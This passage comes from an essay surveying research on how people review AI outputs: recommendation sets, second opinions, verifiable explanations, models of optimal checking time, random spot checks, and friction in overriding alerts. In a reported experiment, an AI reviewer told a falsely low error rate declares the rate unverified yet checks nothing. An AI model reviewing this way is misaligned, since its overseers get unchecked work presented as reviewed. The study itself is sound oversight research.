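Some designers don't let people choose an answer outside the set. In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (2023), people labelled images more accurately when they had to pick from the set than when they could ignore it. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to a game in which 1,600 people fought a spreading wildfire. At each turn, an AI system scored the burning squares a player could put out and blocked those that scored too far below the best one. Players with this restriction did about 30% better than players without it, and over 2% better than the AI alone.

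These gains come from preventing bad overrides, but the same rule would also prevent good ones. If Spitzer's radiologists had been forced to choose from the list, none could have scored above 80%, because the right diagnosis was missing for four of the 20 patients. A forced choice suits a game in which the options are known and a mistake loses points, but it is much harder to defend in medicine, where the reviewer is there partly to notice what the model left out.

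### Evidence without a recommendation

Tim Miller's *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) proposes "evaluative AI", which does not recommend an answer. The system can help rule out unlikely options or suggest new hypotheses, but the person decides which to explore and asks for the evidence for and against each. The reviewer therefore has no recommendation to defer to and already has evidence to cite for the hypothesis they choose.

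Experiments on showing alternatives have had mixed results. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, found that people decided more accurately and relied less on the AI when they saw evidence for each hypothesis instead of a recommendation, though wrongful rejections rose slightly. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) found no significant improvement. Its system showed the evidence only on request, and participants made little use of it.

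That second result points to a practical weakness. A busy physician who has not thought of ketoacidosis has no reason to ask for the evidence on it, so the system has to show her the hypothesis. The approach also works poorly for drafted letters and code, because people who ask AI for those want a finished product, and a table of evidence would leave them to write it themselves.

### Second opinions

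A system can show a second opinion beside its own recommendation. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, tested this in three preregistered experiments with 428, 516 and 336 people, who judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. The AI was right on 15 of the 20 reviews. When people always saw a second opinion, they missed fewer of the AI's errors but wrongly rejected more of its correct answers, and their overall accuracy did not change significantly. It made no difference whether the second opinion was labelled as another person's or another AI's.

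The second opinions were often wrong. In the most critical group, they disagreed with the AI on about 14 of the 20 reviews. The AI made only five errors, so at least nine of those disagreements were with correct answers. The first experiment also did not resemble careful review. Each film review was almost 300 words long, yet the median participant finished the whole task in 176 seconds, or less than nine seconds per review. Many people must have relied on the second opinion instead of reading.

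In the third experiment, people could ask for a second opinion. Those who asked at least once missed fewer errors without rejecting more correct answers, but only when the second opinion usually agreed with the AI. The people who chose to ask may also have been more careful to begin with.

*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) came closer to testing an opposing argument, because each of its AI advisers gave reasons. In the first study, 260 people predicted incomes, reoffending or the outcome of speed dates. They answered on their own, saw advice from one, three or five AI advisers that were each right 70% of the time, and then answered again. People made better decisions with three advisers than with one on incomes (73.7% against 70.6%) and dates (68% against 64%), but not on reoffending. Five advisers gave no further improvement.

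The results for people who initially disagreed with the advice show what effect a dissenting adviser might have. When there are three advisers, "advice" in this table means the majority view.

| Task | Advisers | Kept a right answer against wrong advice | Switched to right advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Income** | One | 49% | 59% |
| | Three, all agreeing | 21% | 90% |
| | Three, one dissenting | 60% | 46% |
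| **Reoffending** | One | 73% | 36% |
| | Three, all agreeing | 42% | 54% |
| | Three, one dissenting | 75% | 31% |
| **Dating** | One | 56% | 42% |
| | Three, all agreeing | 32% | 59% |
| | Three, one dissenting | 65% | 37% |

Participants were far more likely to resist a wrong majority when one adviser dissented, but they were also less likely to follow a right one. These differences are much smaller when the comparison is with a single adviser. The larger effect in that comparison is the harm when all three advisers were wrong together, which is a real risk if a designer takes second opinions from models with similar training. Tsuchiya and Baba did not assign the disagreements at random, and the cases where advisers disagreed may have been harder or easier than the rest, so the dissent may not have caused all of the change.

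A second opinion can rate the answer without naming an alternative. The traffic light in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* showed a number and a colour based on the average of three models' ratings of ChatGPT-5.1's advice. The models came from different families, and three of the six recommendations they rated contained planted errors. Reasoning scores improved by 7.6 points (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), but the ratings appeared alongside an accuracy notice, so the trial cannot separate their effects. It is still the best evidence here that other models' judgments can help physicians deal with flawed advice.

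### Is the ranking to blame?

Spitzer's lists were ranked, and in the printed example GPT-4 labelled the first diagnosis "Best Fit" and explained why each of the other four was less likely. A radiologist who doubted the first diagnosis would have seen an argument against every alternative. Cresswell's sets had no order and no arguments, and people used them well, but the tasks differed too much for the comparison to show much. None of these experiments changed only the order of the alternatives.

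A better experiment would show every participant the same cases with the same first diagnoses. The first diagnosis would be wrong in dozens of cases and right in enough others to measure how often participants reject a correct diagnosis. One group would see only the first diagnosis. The other groups would also see the same four alternatives, listed either by likelihood or in an order they knew to be random, with either arguments against the alternatives or balanced evidence on all five diagnoses. The alternatives would include the right diagnosis in half of the cases where the first was wrong.

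If the ranking causes the harm, a random order should reduce missed errors when the right diagnosis is on the list. If the arguments cause it, balanced evidence should help even when the list is ranked. If any list makes people stop looking, reviewers given a list in any order should do worse than reviewers given a bare answer when the right diagnosis is missing. Removing the ranking would also deprive a radiologist with no opinion of her own of a useful guide, since GPT-4's first diagnosis was right for 13 patients and its second for only three.

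## Making claims cheap to check

A physician who sees two diagnoses side by side still has to find out which one is right. If the screen also shows the line in the patient's record that settles the question, she can decide in seconds. Some designers therefore want every claim in an output to come with whatever a reviewer needs to test it. Anyone who doubts a rejection can then repeat the test.

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation helps a person decide only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer, and that whether it faithfully describes the model's reasoning matters much less. Suppose an AI system reports that a maze has a way through. Given only that answer, a person must either solve the maze or trust the system. If the system also draws its path, she can check whether the path crosses a wall. Similarly, for the large family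 of problems that computer scientists call NP-complete, finding a solution can take exponentially long, but checking a proposed one is quick.

Easy checks can make even a poor system useful. Fok and Weld imagine a person who can sort images into 1,000 categories with 80% accuracy on her own and gets suggestions from an AI that is right only 10% of the time. If she can always tell whether the AI is right, she accepts its correct answers and works out the rest herself, so her accuracy rises to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%. This calculation doesn't include the time she spends rejecting nine out of ten suggestions.

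A highlighted passage can be enough to check an answer in one task but not in another. If a system says Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the supporting sentence in a trusted encyclopedia, the reader can confirm the answer from that sentence alone. If it labels a film review positive and highlights praise for the special effects, the reader learns what influenced the system but not whether the reviewer calls the film terrible elsewhere.

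Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier experiments by whether the AI's explanation let people verify its answer. In all five where it did, people working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone. The same was true in three of the other 24, but in those three, people who saw only the AI's answer and its confidence also did better than people or the AI alone.

Fok and Weld drew this pattern from published results and judged for themselves which explanations allowed verification. The five successes also came from mazes, trivia and other questions with definite answers, while many of the failures involved predictions, such as whether a defendant would reoffend. This difference in tasks could explain much of the difference in results.

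Their argument also bears on whether a rejection stands. They cite psychological research in which groups could solve a puzzle if just one member had the right answer and could demonstrate it. The others had to know enough to recognise the solution, and that member needed the ability, motivation and time to show them. A failed check should persuade a supervisor under the same conditions.

### One maze, several ways to check it

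*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) varied how hard an AI's answer was to check while keeping the task the same. In five experiments, 731 online workers tried to pick the true exit of a maze from four options, with suggestions from an AI that was right about 80% of the time. When a suggestion was wrong, the path shown with it always went through a wall, so people could find the error by checking the path.

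On easy mazes of 10 by 10 squares, drawing the path on the maze did not change how often people accepted wrong exits, presumably because solving the maze took little more effort than following the line. On hard mazes of 50 by 50 squares, drawing the path clearly reduced these errors. The researchers had also predicted a reduction on medium mazes but did not find one.

Other participants saw the same path as a list of directions, such as "left, up, right, up". On medium and hard mazes, they accepted more wrong exits than people who saw the path drawn, and no fewer than people who saw no explanation. The directions contained the same information as the drawing, but checking them meant tracing each step by hand.

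In a small follow-up on hard mazes, the drawn path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong exit. But a program had to detect where the path crossed the wall in order to colour it, and such a program could have rejected the answer without a human reviewer. If software can run a check, it should do so before the output reaches a reviewer.

People also accepted fewer wrong exits when each correct maze earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. In the last experiment, they could choose 100 credits for a maze with only the AI's suggestion, or fewer credits for one that also had an explanation. They gave up about 19 more credits for a drawn path than for written directions, and about 17 more for a drawn path on a medium maze than on an easy one. People seem to have a fair idea of how much effort an explanation saves them.

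The experiments used low-stakes puzzles in which the drawn path always exposed the AI's mistake, whereas a language model can write a convincing reason for a wrong answer. Even so, the experiments are good evidence that the effort of checking affects whether people check. In Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), Vasconcelos says that developers have few explanation techniques that take much less work to verify than the task itself, and suggests that they may need to build some.

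### How long should a reviewer check?

The answer depends on how often outputs are wrong, how long errors take to find and how much harm a missed error does. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, combines these in a model based on the naval search theory of the 1940s. It uses five quantities, all but the first measured in minutes:

- *q* is the share of drafts that are wrong.
- *V* is the time the reviewer spends checking a draft.
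- κ (kappa) is the average time it takes to find an error that is there.
- *R* is the time it takes to repair an error.
- *c* is the time someone loses later if the reviewer misses the error. (This *c* has nothing to do with the criterion.)

The reviewer searches steadily without knowing where the error might be. If there is one, then

chance of finding it within *V* minutes = 1 − exp(−*V*/κ)

With κ = 5, she finds 63% of errors within five minutes and 86% within ten. The expected cost of a draft, in minutes, is the checking time plus the cost of repairing or missing an error:

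*V* + *q* × [(1 − exp(−*V*/κ)) × *R* + exp(−*V*/κ) × *c*]

More checking raises the first term and lowers the second. The total is smallest where its derivative with respect to *V* is zero, which gives

*q* × exp(−*V*/κ) = κ/(*c* − *R*)

The left side is the chance that the draft contains an error the reviewer has not found. Lijo calls the right side *q*†. Another minute of checking finds a remaining error with a probability of about the left side divided by κ, and saves *c* − *R* minutes if it does. It therefore pays for itself only while the remaining risk is above *q*†. If fewer drafts than that are wrong to begin with, checking does not pay at all. Otherwise, solving for *V* gives the best checking time:

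*V* = κ × ln(*q*/*q*†)

Suppose an error takes five minutes to find and ten to repair, and missing one wastes ten hours. Then *q*† = 5/(600 − 10), or 0.85%. If 10% of drafts are wrong, the reviewer should check each one for about 12 minutes, and 0.85% of all drafts will go out with an error. If a better format halves the time it takes to find an error, she should check each draft for about 8 minutes, and only 0.42% will go out with an error.

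Making the reviewer care more about missed errors would also reduce them, but she would have to spend longer checking. If a missed error wasted 20 hours instead of ten, the missed-error rate would again fall to 0.42%, but the best checking time would rise to about 16 minutes, twice as long as when claims are easier to check.

### Why a more accurate model may not reduce missed errors

In Lijo's model, as long as checking is worthwhile, the share of drafts that go out with errors does not depend on the AI's accuracy. The reviewer stops checking when the risk of an error falls to *q*†, which depends on the costs of finding, repairing and missing an error, but not on *q*. With better drafts, she starts at a lower risk and stops at the same point, so she finishes sooner.

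| Drafts that are wrong | Checking time, κ = 5 | Missed errors, κ = 5 | Checking time, κ = 2.5 | Missed errors, κ = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 min | 0.85% | 10.6 min | 0.42% |
| 10% | 12.3 min | 0.85% | 7.9 min | 0.42% |
| 1% | 0.8 min | 0.85% | 2.1 min | 0.42% |
| 0.5% | None | 0.50% | 0.4 min | 0.42% |

With κ = 5, cutting the error rate from 30% to 1% saves 17 minutes a draft but leaves missed errors unchanged. Missed errors start to fall only once the error rate drops below 0.85%, where the reviewer stops checking. Making checks easier reduces missed errors in every row. In the last two rows, it also leads the reviewer to spend longer checking, because more checks become worth making.

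Checking also limits how much time a better model can save. Lijo cites OpenAI's GDPval benchmark of professional tasks, in which experts took an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a finished one. If an expert reviews every output, even an instant and flawless model would make the work only about 3.7 times faster.

The model depends on strong assumptions. Each draft has at most one error that matters, repairs always work, and the reviewer never mistakes a sound claim for an error. She knows the true error rate, decides in advance how long to check, and reads the whole draft instead of stopping at the first problem. If she stops there, the result holds only roughly, and 0.60% of drafts go out with an error when the error rate is 30%, compared with 0.84% when it is 2%. If the chance of finding an error follows a different curve, missed errors no longer stay constant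 as the AI improves.

The most doubtful assumption is that the reviewer counts all ten hours lost to a missed error, because someone else usually loses that time. If she counts only one hour, *q*† rises to 5/(60 − 10), or 10%. At a 10% error rate, she would have no reason to check.

### A reviewer who expects too few errors

Trusting the AI too much can lose more time than it saves, though it also looks efficient. Suppose 10% of drafts are wrong but the reviewer believes that 1% are. She checks each draft for less than a minute instead of 12 and misses errors in 8.5% of drafts instead of 0.85%. By Lijo's formula, which counts the later damage, the net loss is 33.5 minutes a draft. A reviewer who overestimates the error rate tenfold loses only about seven minutes.

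Lijo tested this on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5. Claude checked briefs containing nine figures from three companies' quarterly filings, and some briefs had one planted error. It could look up the true figures one line at a time. Its instructions counted each lookup as three minutes and each missed error as ten hours.

In the main comparison, 30% of the briefs were wrong. When Lijo told the AI reviewer the true error rate, it missed no errors. When Lijo told it the rate was 3%, it made about seven fewer lookups per brief, and none for 29 of the 40 briefs. Nine of the 40 went out with a wrong figure. This saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but lost 135 minutes later. Adding an instruction to treat the 3% rate as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer called the rate unverified and then checked nothing.

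Whenever the reviewer looked up a line that exposed a wrong figure, it corrected the figure, so it missed errors only where it hadn't looked. Similarly, people in the eye-tracking study of mammograms looked less at cancers that the AI had failed to flag.

Other results fit the model less well. In 96% of reviews, the reviewer looked up either none or all nine of the figures, rather than checking gradually more as the true error rate rose. It switched between the two at an error rate somewhere between 2% and 5%. Nine lookups covered the whole brief, so a reviewer that made them all could not miss any errors. The experiment therefore could not test whether better drafts leave missed errors unchanged, and nobody has yet tested that on people.

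### Checking a few requirements at random

Lijo treats checking as one long search through an output, whereas Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) divide it into small checks in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*. They borrow from interactive proofs, a branch of computer science in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover. Interactive proofs have also inspired a way of training models to write checkable solutions.

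Their main example is a conference schedule that an AI has written and describes as free of conflicts. The organizer does not have time to go through all of it, so she follows a protocol:

1. Before questioning the AI, she lists every requirement the schedule must meet. For instance, speakers must be available for their sessions, and no two overlapping sessions can share a speaker or a room.
2. She draws one requirement at random and asks the AI for the records that show the schedule meets it.
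3. She compares those records with the originals. If Lee's keynote runs from 10:00 to 10:30 and Lee's panel starts at 10:15, the check fails and she rejects the schedule.
4. If the check passes, she draws again. She accepts the schedule once it has passed enough checks, and rejects it if she runs out of time first.

The AI's eloquence doesn't affect the result of a check that the organizer does correctly, because the list and the records are fixed. If she rejects the output because she ran out of time, her decision is harder to defend, since she has no failed check to cite.

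To decide how many checks are enough, Zhang and colleagues allow for human mistakes. Let *J* be the number of requirements and *h* the chance that the organizer carries out a check correctly. In the worst case, only one requirement is broken and a botched check always passes. The chance that a faulty schedule survives *n* checks is then at most

(1 − *h*/*J*)^*n*

For a ten-session schedule with 100 requirements and an organizer who gets 90% of checks right, it takes 332 passed checks to bring this down to 5%. That is more than three times the number of requirements, because the organizer draws from the full list each time and may check the same requirement more than once. Zhang and colleagues allow her only 20 checks in this example.

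The reviewer does better if she crosses off each requirement as she checks it. We assume for now that she makes no mistakes. If a schedule breaks *b* of its 20 requirements, the chance that *n* checks miss all the broken ones is the number of ways to choose *n* of the 20 − *b* unbroken requirements, divided by the number of ways to choose *n* of all 20.

| Broken requirements, out of 20 | Checks for a miss rate of 5% or less, without repeats | With repeats |
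|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 59 |
| 2 | 16 | 29 |
| 3 | 12 | 19 |
| 6 | 7 | 9 |
| 10 | 4 | 5 |

If only one of the 20 requirements is broken, sampling saves the reviewer almost no work. After 18 checks, there is still a 10% chance that she hasn't found it. If six are broken, the chance that she misses them all is 4.4% after seven checks.

Human mistakes widen the gap. Suppose the organizer overlooks a broken requirement one time in ten even when she checks it. If only one is broken, she still has a 10% chance of missing it after checking the whole list, so she can't get that chance down to 5% without checking some requirements twice. If six are broken, one extra check is enough, because she is unlikely to overlook several in a row.

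She may also misread a time and mark a requirement as failed when the schedule meets it. If this happens in 2% of checks, she will wrongly reject a sound schedule 32% of the time with 19 checks and 13% of the time with seven. Every additional check lowers the risk of missing an error but raises the risk of a wrongful rejection. Rechecking each failed requirement would prevent most wrongful rejections, but the protocol doesn't include this step.

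### Errors that show in many places

In the schedule example, the number of checks a reviewer needs to make depends mostly on how many of the possible checks a wrong answer would fail. A good format therefore makes a wrong answer fail in many places, so a reviewer who looks at only a few is likely to find a failure.

Lijo's experiment contains a small example. When the planted error was another company's figure, the same number appeared twice in the brief, which didn't happen when the figure was copied from the wrong quarter. When the AI reviewer made between one and nine lookups, it caught 89% of the errors that used another company's figure, compared with 44% to 67% of other kinds.

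Zhang and colleagues use a more powerful example from mathematics to compare small checks with one large one. Suppose an AI multiplies two tables of numbers, **A** and **B**, each with 20 rows and 20 columns, and gives the result as **C**. Spot checks would probably miss a single wrong entry among the 400 in **C**. In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds published a better test. The reviewer picks a random column **t** of zeros and ones, multiplies it by **B** and then by **A**, and compares the result with **C** times **t**. Every entry of **C** can affect this comparison, so an error anywhere makes the two results differ for at least half of the possible choices of **t**. Five tests, each with a new random column, all miss the error at most once in 32 tries.

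Zhang and colleagues estimate that a person who repeats the whole multiplication with a calculating tool would miss a wrong result up to 6.2% of the time because of slips. For five random tests, the figure is 3.3%, including slips. These estimates rest on assumed values for mental effort. If the full multiplication were half as demanding as assumed, its figure would fall to 3.4%, almost the same as for the random tests. Nobody has yet measured how reliably people carry out such checks.

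Few outputs have a mathematical structure like this, but designers can add some redundancy. A reply to a patient could list each symptom from her message next to the proposed diagnosis and state whether the diagnosis explains it. Each symptom would give the physician another chance to catch a wrong diagnosis, and the physician could cite any symptom that did not fit.

### Claims with no cheap check

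Fok and Weld believe that most tasks do not allow easy verification, however the AI explains its answer. For example, nobody can look up whether a defendant will reoffend. A reviewer can check the facts behind the prediction, but the outcome also depends on chance and on circumstances that nobody recorded.

A reviewer may still spot a fatal flaw in the AI's reasoning, such as basing a lung cancer diagnosis on a mark outside the lung. This happens less often than designers might hope, because an AI can reach a wrong answer for a plausible reason. It can also reach a right answer for a bad reason, and a reviewer who rejects that answer makes a mistake. Even if she avoids that mistake, she still has to solve the problem herself.

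A check can also be one-sided, allowing a reviewer to reject the AI's argument but not to conclude that the opposite is true. For example, if the AI's path through a maze crosses a wall, the path is wrong, but the maze may still have a way through.

Some checks are easy only for experts. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 about its answers without a fixed list of checks. On difficult science questions, Haiku accepted 15% of Sonnet's wrong initial answers unchanged and 67% of its right ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, which is even harder, it accepted 32% of the wrong answers and 25% of the right ones. Haiku may have done worse on the harder questions because it did not know enough to ask about the points that mattered. Human reviewers who lack the relevant expertise may have the same problem.

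Omissions are especially hard to check because there is no claim on the screen to test. *VArify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot that answers questions about food from a database of facts taken from scientific papers. When a user asked why spinach is good for gout, the system found gout in the database but did not recognise spinach as something to look up. The only sign of this failure was a missing row in its table of matches. Six people with experience in food science used an improved version, and some noticed gaps in the database from their own knowledge. They could not check information that was missing from both the system's results and their own knowledge.

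The reply about a stomach bug in Biro's study had the same fault, so a physician could have checked every sentence and still missed the ketoacidosis. The schedule protocol avoids this problem because the organizer writes a complete list of requirements before she questions the AI. Medicine has no complete list of possible diagnoses, but a clinic could require every reply about a vomiting child to address a short list of dangerous conditions. A reply that left out ketoacidosis would then fail a check that takes seconds, though the check would not catch the omission of a condition that nobody had thought to list.

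## Changing the effort it takes to overrule the AI

Better warnings and easier checks achieve little if acting on them takes more work than ignoring them. Suppose a physician notices, using a checklist, that an AI-drafted reply about a child's stomach bug never mentions ketoacidosis. She can still send the draft with one click, while rejecting it means writing a new reply and perhaps phoning the child's parents.

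Suppose that rejecting a draft takes *r* minutes longer than sending it, that sending a wrong draft would later cost her *L* minutes, and that she puts the chance of an error at *s*. Rejecting saves her time only if

*s* > *r*/*L*

If rejecting a draft takes the reviewer six extra minutes and a missed error would take up 30 minutes of her time, she will send any draft she thinks is less than 20% likely to be wrong. If a button turned the draft into a request for an urgent call and cut the extra work to 90 seconds, she would reject any draft she thought was more than 5% likely to be wrong.

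The formula also shows that when rejecting a draft takes less work, the reviewer rejects more sound drafts as well as more wrong ones, with no change in how well she tells them apart. Extra effort can help her tell them apart only if it makes her look at evidence she would otherwise have skipped.

### Who does the extra work

A designer can make either the person who accepts or the person who rejects act, wait or give reasons.

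| | Work for the person who accepts | Work for the person who rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Act** | Open the patient's record before sending a draft | Write a new reply |
| **Wait** | The "send" button stays inactive for 30 seconds | The order stays on hold until a pharmacist approves it |
| **Give reasons** | Name the evidence that supports an alert | Explain in writing why the alert is wrong |

Review tools usually make rejecting the AI's draft more work than accepting it, often unintentionally, because the draft already exists and the alternative does not. Some designers do this deliberately. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* describes alerts at Sanford Health, an American health system, that appear when a patient's genes make certain painkillers a poor choice. The alert removes the painkiller by default and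 offers to order naproxen instead. A clinician who agrees has almost nothing to do, which is convenient if the alert is right.

### Making the reviewer find evidence before accepting

An experiment with online exams shows what can happen when a reviewer has to do work to accept the AI's output. In *When Machines Mislead*, Belzak, Niu and Ortmann Lee (2025) studied proctors of the Duolingo English Test, who check recordings of exams for cheating. An AI model analyses the rhythm of each test taker's typing and raises an alert if the person seems to be copying a text instead of composing one. A proctor then watches the video and upholds or rejects the alert. The researchers estimate that the model flags about 1% of people who are not copying.

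For each of two studies, the researchers chose 170 sessions in which neither the model nor the proctors had found cheating. They attached fabricated alerts to these sessions and secretly mixed the sessions into the proctors' ordinary work. The test takers already had their scores, so a wrong decision could not affect them.

In the first study, in early 2025, proctors rejected only 50% of the fabricated alerts. Angel Ortmann Lee (2026) said in the talk *Build AI Systems for Discernment, Not Approval* that these proctors consistently scored above 90% on routine accuracy checks, so they were competent by the company's usual standards.

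The guidelines at the time told proctors to look for suspicious behaviour in the video, such as irregular typing, unusual body movements or irregular eye movements. The alert had already reported irregular typing, so a proctor could uphold it by citing the same typing. In March 2025 Duolingo removed irregular typing from the list, added external resources, such as a text to copy from, and gave a new instruction: "Do not apply this signal flag if no suspicious behaviors are observed." The company did not change the model or the screen.

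In the second study, conducted in July 2025, proctors rejected 71% of the fabricated alerts. The new rule made it harder to uphold an alert and easier to defend rejecting one. A proctor who had watched the video and seen nothing suspicious could now cite the guidelines instead of her own impression.

Proctors also rejected more of the alerts that the model had really raised, 13% under the new guidelines instead of 9% under the old ones. Nobody knows how many of these genuine alerts were correct, so the increase could be good or bad. If all of them were correct, proctors let four more cheats go per 100 alerts. But if 18 of every 100 were false, and proctors rejected those as often as they rejected the fabricated alerts, the false alerts alone would account for nine rejections under the old guidelines and about 13 under the new ones, and proctors would have let no cheats go.

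That second case may be too generous. When the model flags someone by mistake, the person's typing presumably looks odd, whereas the researchers attached their fabricated alerts to sessions that the model had classified as normal. Still, rejection rose much more for fabricated alerts than for genuine ones, so the proctors probably didn't just become stricter about all alerts.

The old guidelines had also led to very unequal treatment.

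| Test takers | Fabricated alerts rejected, old guidelines | New guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| **Western** | 68% | 87% |
| **Chinese** | 18% | 71% |
| **Indian** | 40% | 58% |

Under the old guidelines, proctors upheld more than four in five fabricated alerts against Chinese test takers. Requiring visible evidence may make proctors rely less on their assumptions about who cheats. These groups were small, with 15 to 30 people in each study, and only the increase for Chinese test takers was statistically significant.

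Belzak and colleagues did not randomly assign proctors to the old or new guidelines. They ran the studies about five months apart with different exam sessions, and the test's visual design changed in between, so something other than the guidelines may have caused part of the improvement. A randomised trial would be easy to run, since half of the proctors could receive the new instructions later than the rest.

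### When dismissing a warning becomes a habit

Hospitals have dealt with this kind of friction for longer. Their prescribing software warns clinicians about risky doses and drug combinations, and clinicians can override the warnings.

*Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) studied warnings about giving warfarin, a blood thinner, together with common painkillers such as ibuprofen, a combination that raises the risk of bleeding. One group of clinicians saw a standard alert that they could ignore, and they went ahead with the order after 72% of the alerts. Another group saw a customised alert that they had to answer, and they went ahead after 75%, so requiring a response made no detectable difference.

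In its summary of a second trial, *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert* (Strom, Schinnar and Aberra, 2010), the US patient safety agency notes that clinicians ignore many warnings, especially those that seem to have little clinical importance. Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues (2015) warn in *Physicians' responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* that the number of alerts can burden clinicians so much that they override important ones too.

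Rejecting a warning can become so easy that it is automatic. Suppose 19 warnings in 20 make no difference to the patient. Reading all 20 seems to take more time than it saves, so a clinician learns to close them without reading them. An organisation that sees only her override rate might mistake this for independent judgment.

People can also accept by habit. Ortmann Lee observes that programmers click "yes" repeatedly when a coding agent requests approval for every file or function. In both cases, the software prompts people too often and one answer takes no thought. One remedy is to prompt them less. In April 2023, Sanford Health stopped showing its painkiller alerts in surgical areas, where the orders last only a short time, to reduce alert fatigue.

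### Hard stops and written reasons

The second trial by Strom and colleagues made overriding much harder. It concerned warfarin and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that strengthens warfarin's effect. The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals to usual practice or to a "nearly hard stop" that essentially prevented them from ordering the two drugs together. They counted it as a success if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes.

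Clinicians went ahead in 86.5% of cases under usual practice and in 42.8% with the hard stop, a far larger change than the mandatory response had produced.

The university's review board stopped the trial after six months because the hard stop had delayed treatment for four patients who needed one of the drugs. IBTimes' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment* reports delays of up to three days. According to Penn Medicine, none of the four came to harm. About one in 49 of the 194 hard stops led to a delay serious enough to count against the trial. The trial's measure of success could not detect these delays, because it counted a cancelled order as a good result whether or not the patient needed the drug.

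Asking for a written reason is a milder form of friction. In 2016 Meeker and colleagues published a randomised trial with 248 clinicians at 47 primary care practices in Boston and Los Angeles. When clinicians in one group prescribed an antibiotic for an illness that rarely needs one, the software prompted them for a written reason, which went into the patient's record. Their rate of inappropriate prescribing fell by seven percentage points more than the control group's. Showing another group a list of alternative treatments had no statistically significant effect.

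The requirement to give reasons did not create a lasting habit. USC Price School's *Findings indicate that low-cost interventions could continue to work* reports that inappropriate prescribing in that group rose from 6.1% to 10.2% in the year after the prompts ended, while the control group's rate fell from 14% to 12%. CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship* reports that only a third group, whose members had learned how their prescribing compared with that of the best performers, still did better than the controls a year later.

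These trials are strong evidence that friction changes behaviour, but the researchers counted fewer overrides as success because they assumed that the software was right. That measure is wrong for AI review, since a hard stop or a compulsory explanation will also discourage justified rejections when the AI is wrong. An organisation that asks reviewers to explain every override but no acceptances should expect more missed errors.

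Alerts are also wrong often enough for this to matter. *System-Wide, Electronic Health Record–Based Medication Alerts for Appropriate Prescribing*, a pilot randomised trial from 2022 and 2023, tested alerts about mistakes in prescribing newer blood thinners. The designers developed the alerts in several stages with their intended users, and only one prescriber asked to leave the trial. Even so, 16 of the 243 alerts were false because the software had incomplete data. If the alerts had been hard stops, about one in 15 would have wrongly blocked a prescription.

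The wider research on prescribing alerts is weaker than these examples suggest. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review, covers 13 randomised trials and 56 studies that compared prescribing before and after a change. Only two of the trials concealed which group the next participant would join, and only 12 of the before-and-after studies allowed for seasonal effects.

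### Making people think before they accept

Psychologists use the term "cognitive forcing" for designs that interrupt a quick, intuitive decision and make the person reason about it. The idea comes from medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve the same purpose.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such designs with 199 online participants. For each pictured meal, participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI made suggestions and explained them, but for a quarter of the meals it named the wrong ingredient. In one forcing design, people had to click a button to see the suggestion. In another, they had to wait 30 seconds for it. In the third, they had to decide on their own first and could then change their answer. Other participants saw the suggestion immediately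 or had no AI.

The figures below show how people did at picking the right ingredient to replace.

| | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 56% | 57% | 42% |
| Correct, meals where the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 64% | 48% | – |

Forcing people to think helped them catch a good number of errors they would otherwise have missed, though they still did much worse on the meals the AI got wrong than people who had never seen its suggestion. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly. Overall accuracy hardly changed, which implies that accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% on the three quarters of meals the AI got right. Vasconcelos and colleagues also criticize forcing for reducing reliance on correct predictions as well as wrong ones. They suggest thinking of it as a change in the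 effort required, because it removes the option of accepting an answer without thought.

Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is wrong. Let *p* be the share of wrong suggestions. Forcing adds 19 correct answers for every 100 wrong suggestions and loses about five for every 100 right ones, so it improves accuracy only if

0.19 × *p* > 0.05 × (1 − *p*)

which is true when *p* is above roughly 21%. This is a rough estimate from one unusual task, and it treats both kinds of mistake as equally harmful. If a missed error does five times as much harm as a wrongful rejection, forcing pays off when only about 5% of suggestions are wrong.

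In the same experiment, the more participants trusted a system and wanted to use it often, the worse they did when it was wrong. A company that picks the design its users say they prefer may therefore let more errors through.

### Does the extra thinking have to be about the error?

Later experiments suggest that making people do more is not enough. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review AI-written plans and drafts for office tasks, such as analyzing product reviews. Three of the five outputs contained planted errors. Before judging the drafts, some participants answered questions about what each step of the plan assumed, some considered how the result would change if a step were different, some did both, and the rest did neither.

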